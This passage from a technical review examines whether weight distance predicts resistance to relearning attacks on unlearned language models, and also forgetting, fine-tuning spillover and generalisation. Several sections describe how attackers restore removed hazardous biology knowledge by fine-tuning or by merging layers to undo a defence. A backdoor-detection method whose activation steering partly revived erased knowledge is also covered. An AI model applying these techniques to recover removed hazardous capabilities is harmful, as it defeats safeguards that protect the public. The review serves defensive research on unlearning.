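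This is weak evidence about parameter distance. The researchers did not measure how far any of the models had moved, and by distance they mean distance to weights that do well on the harmful data, not to the original model. Training also failed so early that a difference in starting point had little chance to matter. Prior unlearning did make a difference at a factor of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, where all three attacks broke a model unlearned with GradDiff but at least one failed to break the model without unlearning. However, GradDiff may have changed the curvature as well as the distance, so this result doesn't show whether distance caused the difference.

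SpecDef offers little security against an informed attacker, who can merge each inserted layer with its neighbour. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a more general limit on defences that work by enlarging singular values. If the largest singular value in the network is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by splitting every layer into $k$ layers. For example, a value of 1,000,000 falls to 100 when $k$ is 3. But this makes the model larger in proportion to $k$.

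A mild version of the same change can speed up an attack. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied one to several unlearned models that had not reached 60 per cent on the biology questions within 510 steps. After the change, the RMU model reached that score in 23 steps on average, the NPO model in 73 and the GradDiff model in 196. They also ran the necessary control, which the test of filtered data lacked, and found that the change sped up the Llama model without unlearning from 100 steps to 20. Compared with that faster model, RMU had almost no resistance left, while GradDiff still took roughly ten times as long, though its runs varied widely. Changing how the weights are represented therefore showed that some of the apparent resistance was superficial, but did not show this for all of it.

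### Equal lengths in different directions

Distance omits the direction of the change, even between models that nobody has rescaled. The *Basin-Like Loss Landscape* study, described earlier, found that Qwen2.5-7B tolerates long moves in random directions but not a short move in the worst direction. An earlier version of that study, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), found the same contrast between random and worst directions in models from the Llama and Mistral families, with both directions scaled to the same length.

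How far a model could move at random without damaging an ability also depended on the ability. Coding was more fragile than basic language skill in Llama and Qwen, while in Mistral safety was unusually fragile. A single distance threshold would therefore not protect all of a model's abilities equally.

Fine-tuning directions fell between the two extremes. The researchers scaled the changes from three kinds of fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B to a common length. The change from the developer's own further training was about as harmless as a random one, while the change from training on a general instruction dataset did damage sooner. Every ability quickly collapsed along the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful examples. The later version of the study reports that skills other than safety survived this training, so the extent of that damage is uncertain.

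Chen, Dong and colleagues also use a theorem in which distance does limit how much behaviour can change, whatever the direction. It concerns a model's average score after adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its weights. If the score $J$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,J(\theta_1+\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}\,J(\theta_0+\varepsilon)\,\big| \le \frac{\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|_2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

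The score could be accuracy on the forget set, with $\theta_0$ as the unlearned model and $\theta_1$ as the model after an attack. The theorem then gives a minimum distance that an attack must cover to restore a given amount of behaviour, but that distance is tiny. The researchers estimate that Qwen2.5-7B keeps its safety behaviour under noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.003. At that noise level, a move of 0.0075 is enough for the theorem to allow any change in the score from 0 to 1. They report that such noise-tolerant regions can be made five times as wide, which would raise the figure to about 0.04. By comparison, typical training-based unlearning moved even a much smaller model by about 1. The limit is this weak because it has to hold in every direction, including the worst one.

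### What the leading directions reveal

The direction of a weight change can sometimes identify what a model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the change in a weight matrix into its singular components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of component $i$ (not the noise level above), $v_i$ is the input direction it responds to and $u_i$ is the output direction it affects. The squared distance for the matrix is the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$, so it does not depend on the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$.

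Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They ran the model on ordinary conversations to record how closely its activity aligned with each direction, then flagged any new input that produced an alignment outside the normal range. The method needs the base model's weights but none of the fine-tuning data.

The first tests of the method used models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine setups, the method caught between 93 and 100 per cent of triggered responses and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of harmless inputs. In one of the models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so the largest part of a change isn't always the most informative.

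The results on unlearned models were more mixed. The method detected questions about the removed topics between 36 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to steer the models' activity, which partly restored hazardous knowledge in a version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU. This required no further training, so the change made by unlearning helped to undo the removal in that model.

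They also examined instruction-tuned models released by companies and research groups. The leading directions indicated training on mathematical problems, emoji use and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, whereas a distance could have shown only that the models had changed. OLMo's developers publish their fine-tuning data, and the researchers found relevant examples in it.

### Measures that ignore reparameterisation

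Researchers could remove the effect of known reparameterisations before measuring parameter distance. For queries and keys, they could compare the two models' products $W_Q^\top W_K$, which rescaling doesn't affect. For hidden units, they could match similar units before subtracting, as Lubana and colleagues did when they looked for barriers. These corrections would stop a developer from inflating the distance in the ways described above, though each handles only the symmetry it was designed for. FRAG would need similar corrections, because it is also calculated from individual weight changes.

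Fisher-weighted distance only partly solves this problem. With the full Fisher matrix, a very small rescaling correctly has almost zero length, but a large one does not, because the formula is accurate only for small changes. The usual shortcut, keeping only the matrix's diagonal, loses much of this benefit. The effects of changing the queries and the keys cancel through the off-diagonal entries, so without those entries even a tiny rescaling counts as a real change.

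KL divergence avoids the problem because it depends only on the outputs. But for the same reason, it can't detect knowledge that a model has stopped showing, such as the Korean that Lee and colleagues' bilingual student model relearned quickly.

Even with a perfect correction for reparameterisation, distance would not reliably predict recovery time, because both versions of the unlearned BERT-Tiny model would get the same score although one recovered in 280 updates and the other in 25. Their recovery times differ because the attack uses plain gradient descent, which depends on how the weights are scaled. Natural gradient descent, which uses the Fisher matrix to adjust each step, is designed to avoid this dependence, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues leave open how it would affect recovery. They argue that a guarantee of robustness would have to limit an attacker's progress throughout training.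 A measurement of the released weights can't provide that guarantee alone, because the properties that determine how fast a model learns can change during the attack.

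## Distance as a predictor of forgetting, generalisation and performance under distribution shift

Researchers also use parameter distance to predict how well a model keeps its old skills, how well it handles unfamiliar inputs, and how well a network trained from scratch performs on new examples. They treat a small distance as a good sign in all three cases, whereas in unlearning they look for a large one. If distance measured how much a model has lost, it should at least predict how much the model forgets its old skills.

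### Forgetting of old skills

Many methods for preventing catastrophic forgetting restrict how far the weights move. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, they tested whether the size of the weight change predicts forgetting.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, so they could compare models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the language model's scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, but the model lost older skills when supervised fine-tuning brought it to the same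 accuracy on the new task.

Finding out what predicts forgetting required far more runs, so the researchers switched to a network with about half a million weights. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, using 500 images of each, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, and any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a model could solve the task perfectly in many ways. Some of these changed its outputs much more than others.

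The researchers tried five training methods with about 500 runs each, counting checkpoints saved partway through. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the new task | Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
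| Outputs on the new task | Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Outputs on the new task | Total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs on the new task | L2 | 0.56 |
| Weights | Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights | Spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights | L1 | 0.34 |
| Internal activity | L2 | 0.55 |
| Internal activity | L1 | 0.52 |

Forward KL compares the original model's probabilities $\pi_0$ with the fine-tuned model's probabilities $\pi$, and gives most weight to answers that the original model favoured:

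$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose the original model gives the labels 4 and 8 a probability of 50 per cent each for some image, and the fine-tuned model gives them 1 and 99 per cent. The forward KL is about 1.6, although both models always choose an even digit. Reverse KL swaps the two models and is about 0.6, because it gives little weight to a label that the fine-tuned model has almost dropped.

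The weight measures did much worse than forward KL, but an R² of 0.58 is not negligible. Shenfeld and colleagues report that some large weight changes caused no forgetting and some small ones did. Plain L2 distance is missing from their table, so the experiment doesn't directly test the measure that most unlearning papers use. The comparison also comes entirely from the small network, because for language models they give an R² of 0.71 for forward KL and no figures for weight changes.

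The low score for Fisher-weighted distance is surprising, because for small weight changes this distance should closely track the change in the model's outputs on the old task. The most likely reason is that many runs moved the weights too far for that approximation to hold.

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed KL deliberately. For each digit image, they calculated the labels that would make the model perfectly accurate with the smallest possible KL from its original outputs. If the model gave an even digit a 40 per cent chance of being 0 and a 10 per cent chance of being 4, training would use the label 0 four times as often as 4. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the choice of algorithm. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of KL from that of distance,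 because labels close to a model's existing outputs probably also move its weights less.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They agree that reinforcement learning forgets less, and attribute this to training on answers that the current model has just produced. But the Pearson correlation between KL on the new task and the average loss on other tasks was only 0.52, which gives an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted curves that could bend, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

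The figure of 0.52 comes from 18 models, produced by training two small language models on three tasks with three methods. In all six combinations of model and task, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. The other two methods were supervised training on the model's own earlier answers and supervised training on a larger model's answers. Of these two, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six combinations. KL therefore separates reinforcement learning from supervised training but does little to predict which supervised method forgets less, much as parameter distance separated pruned from trained models without ranking the models within each group.

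Pooling different tasks probably lowers the correlation too. On an arithmetic puzzle, reinforcement learning gave the small Llama model a KL of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks. On general-knowledge questions, supervised training gave the small Qwen model a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14 percentage points. KL adds up over all the words in an answer, so a task with long answers can produce a large value even if each word's probabilities change little. Like distance, KL is mainly useful for comparisons within the same task and model.

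Chen, Razin and colleagues found that supervised training at a tenth of the usual learning rate caused less forgetting, but the model also learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data. They did not measure weight changes. The result would fit an effect of distance, but a lower learning rate also changes the model's outputs less.

### Why a short move can change unrelated answers

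In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues dispute the idea that models forget because their weights drift too far. They study "fine-tuning spillover", a change in a model's answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning. In one published example, researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

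Even in a model with two weights, a shorter move can change the output for an unrelated input more than a longer one does. Suppose the output is the first input number times the first weight, plus the second input number times the second weight, and fine-tuning must raise the output for the input (1, 1) by 1. Gradient descent raises each weight by 0.5, which is the shortest possible move, a distance of about 0.71. This also raises the output for the unrelated input (1, 0) by 0.5. Raising only the second weight by 1 would make the same correction and leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged, although the model would move further, a distance of 1.

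A penalty on distance from the starting weights doesn't help here, because it shortens the move without changing its direction. A penalty strong enough to halve the move to 0.25 per weight would reduce the unrelated change to 0.25, but it would also halve the intended change.

Awasthi and colleagues generalise this into a lower limit on spillover. For a linear model with a single output $f$, each step of gradient descent moves the weights along some mixture of the fine-tuning inputs. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest typical change in the unrelated outputs when the weights move a distance of 1 in any direction of this kind. Then a move of $\Delta$ gives

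$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\gamma^2\|\Delta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|_2}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The left side is an average over the unrelated inputs, $r$ lists the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and $\sigma$ is the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs that a move of length 1 can produce. The second inequality holds because correcting errors of size $\|r\|_2$ requires a move of at least $\|r\|_2/\sigma$. If $\gamma$ is above zero, correcting the errors completely must therefore cause some spillover.

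Distance appears in the middle of this formula, and it still matters because a longer move in a fixed direction causes more spillover. But the result shows that a developer can't reduce the distance below a certain point without leaving the fine-tuning unfinished, and that the spillover at this point depends on $\gamma$.

The proof extends to non-linear models if the weights move so little that each output changes almost in proportion to the move. The proof assumes squared error, plain gradient descent and few fine-tuning examples. The limit weakens with more examples, because $\gamma$ reflects the least harmful of the directions those examples allow.

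The experiments used artificial data and small models, including one with a single attention layer. Awasthi and colleagues varied how many of six underlying directions the fine-tuning inputs shared with the unrelated inputs. As the number of shared directions rose from zero to six, average spillover rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model and from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in a linear model. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights made the attention model move much less, but spillover remained large when the two sets of inputs shared many directions.

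They also spread the unrelated inputs further from the fine-tuning inputs and found that spillover rose, which they take as evidence against explanations based on input similarity. This evidence is weaker because the spreading also made the inputs larger, and the same weight change has a greater effect on a larger input. None of the experiments used a pretrained language model. The theory shows that staying close to the initialisation does not rule out side effects, but it does not show how much staying close helps in practice.

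### Staying close for the sake of unfamiliar inputs

The penalty in that experiment is an old idea. L2-SP, a method from 2018 for adapting pretrained image classifiers, trains on the new task's error $\ell$ plus a charge for leaving the starting checkpoint:

$$\ell(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while L2-SP pulls them towards their pretrained values. The reasoning is that pretraining on a large, varied set of images produces features that work on many kinds of image, and that fine-tuning on a narrow set can damage those features.

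WiSE-FT, from 2021, fine-tunes normally and then averages the weights from before and after:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, with weight $\alpha$ on the fine-tuned ones, gives a model at exactly $\alpha$ times the fine-tuned model's distance from initialisation. The method's developers reported that it was more accurate than fine-tuning alone on unfamiliar images and no less accurate on familiar ones. The best results usually came from intermediate values of $\alpha$, so moving less helped only up to a point. Averaging may also work for a reason unrelated to distance, since it can combine what each model does well.

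Closeness can also preserve a fault. As noted earlier, fine-tuning on clean images can fail to stop a classifier relying on a misleading cue.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), a more recent comparison of seven fine-tuning strategies on six kinds of training image, gives little support to the idea that the least movement is best. Linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, had the lowest robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image, at 61 per cent. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, had the highest, at 73 per cent. The other strategies gave similar results to full fine-tuning.

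Linear probing leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so the model closest to initialisation did worst here. But a model that can train only its output layer may learn the task less well. The scores are also peaks, so they would not show a decline if training continued and the weights moved further. A direct test would compare fully fine-tuned models that did equally well on familiar images but had moved different distances.

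In the same comparison, models trained on realistic images, which are closest to the pretraining data, had lower robustness (64 per cent) than models trained on infographics (73 per cent) or quick drawings (72 per cent). Adapting to drawings presumably takes a larger weight change, so this also seems to be evidence against the idea that staying close to the initial weights predicts robustness. However, each model was tested on different images, and recognising crude drawings after training on realistic images may be harder than the reverse.

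Bae, Yoo and Ahmed (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, try to predict robustness from the pretrained weights themselves, using statistics calculated from their singular values. Across 116 models, a single statistic ranked robustness only weakly, because higher values went with greater robustness in some groups of models and less in others. When they chose a statistic separately for each group, it put 92 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That figure is probably too high, because they chose and tested the statistics on the same models.

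This statistic is not a distance, and it can't distinguish two runs of the same method from the same checkpoint. But the reversal between groups shows why pooling distances from different architectures and training methods can be misleading. The overall correlation can be weak even when there are strong relationships in opposite directions within the groups, and an apparently strong correlation can come from differences between the groups.

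### Distance from random weights as a measure of generalisation

In research on generalisation, "initialisation" does mean the random weights a network starts from. Researchers in this area try to explain why a network that fits its training examples also does well on new examples of the same kind. Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test error using the variety of functions a model could represent. If that variety is measured by counting weights, the bound is useless for modern networks, which have enough weights to memorise random labels yet still do well on real data.

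Distance from initialisation seemed a better way to measure this variety. A network that has to stay near its random starting point can represent fewer functions than one free to go anywhere, so it has less scope to memorise noise. Making a network wider adds weights and increases their total norm, but training need not move the network any further. Zhang and Louis cite theoretical limits and experiments that supported this use of distance, then test how it responds to small changes in training. The version they use divides by the number of training examples $n$:

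$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|W_i - W_i^0\|_F^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the matrix for layer $i$ and $W_i^0$ is its random starting value. If a network moves a distance of 30, the measure is 0.3 with 10,000 examples and about 0.13 with 50,000.

More training data should reduce both test error and a good measure of generalisation. Zhang and Louis trained DenseNet-121, an image classifier, on increasing amounts of data at a learning rate of 0.01. The measure fell steadily with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but with Adam it fell and then rose again, although test accuracy changed similarly with both optimisers. When they trained ResNet-50, another classifier, with Adam, the measure fell smoothly at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.001 it stayed level for a long time and then fell sharply.

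Like the path norm described earlier, distance from initialisation can keep changing after a network has fitted its training data. Under Adam, the distance continued to rise after ResNet-50 had classified every training image correctly, but under gradient descent with momentum it stayed almost constant.

They then compared runs on two datasets and three architectures, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. For pairs of runs with nearly equal test errors, they calculated the typical difference in the logarithm of each measure. A result of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between such runs. Distance measured with the spectral norm was among the unstable measures, even after they subtracted the variation due to random seeds. Stability is necessary for a useful measure but far from sufficient. The number of weights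 was perfectly stable, but it is the same for every run of an architecture and so can't explain why one run does better than another.

Their most striking result concerns networks in which normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights, so that multiplying every weight by a positive number leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules for such a network can produce identical outputs at every step while the weights move apart. The first uses a constant learning rate and constant weight decay. The second raises the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match. After $t$ steps, the weights are related by

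$$\tilde\theta_t = \alpha^{-t}\,\theta_t$$

for a constant $\alpha$ slightly below 1. With $\alpha = 0.9998$, the second network's weights are about 7 times as large as the first's after 10,000 steps and about 22,000 times as large after 50,000. Both networks start from the same random weights, so their distances from initialisation eventually differ enormously.

This strengthens the earlier argument about rescaling because the difference comes from training rather than from editing the weights by hand. But the schedule is unusual, and the theorem requires the whole network's outputs to be independent of scale, so the result doesn't show that such large discrepancies are common.

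Some researchers defend this sensitivity because the optimiser affects which solution a network finds, so a good measure should respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree when the solutions really differ, but object to measures that change a lot when performance barely changes. They favour measures based on the functions a network computes. The one they test tracks dataset difficulty better than weight-based measures do, but it can't distinguish between training procedures because it depends only on the architecture and the data.

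### Applying these results to removed behaviour

L2-SP penalises moving away from a model's starting weights, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Dist Reg rewards it. Both can be sensible, because developers want to preserve what a model knows when fine-tuning it and disrupt some of that knowledge when unlearning. But an unlearned model also has to keep its other skills. If distance alone caused forgetting, a larger move would damage those skills along with the hazardous knowledge. The direction of the move therefore matters in unlearning for the same reason as in ordinary fine-tuning.

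The spillover argument also applies to a relearning attack, which is itself fine-tuning. An attacker trains on some examples in the hope of restoring forgotten answers to other questions. Success should then depend on whether the training examples push the weights in directions that affect those answers. This fits well with Yoon and colleagues' finding that similarly worded questions produced similar gradients and restored forgotten names. But the theory limits only how much the answers change. It doesn't show that they change back to the old ones, which requires the unlearned model to have kept something useful.

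KL divergence is harder to apply to relearning. Shenfeld and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in test scores after training, and KL is a natural predictor of that drop because it measures how much the model's outputs change. Relearning depends on knowledge that the model keeps but that doesn't appear in its outputs, and the Korean experiment showed that KL can't detect such knowledge.

Some of what these studies count as forgetting may not be permanent. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a lower benchmark score can reflect a change in answer format as well as a real loss of ability, and Chen, Razin and colleagues cite work in which a little retraining restored lost skills. Even a weight measure that predicted the drop in scores perfectly might not predict whether the skill could be recovered.

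For unlearned models, the fragility results are mainly a reason to keep the learning rate, optimiser and stopping point the same when comparing distances.
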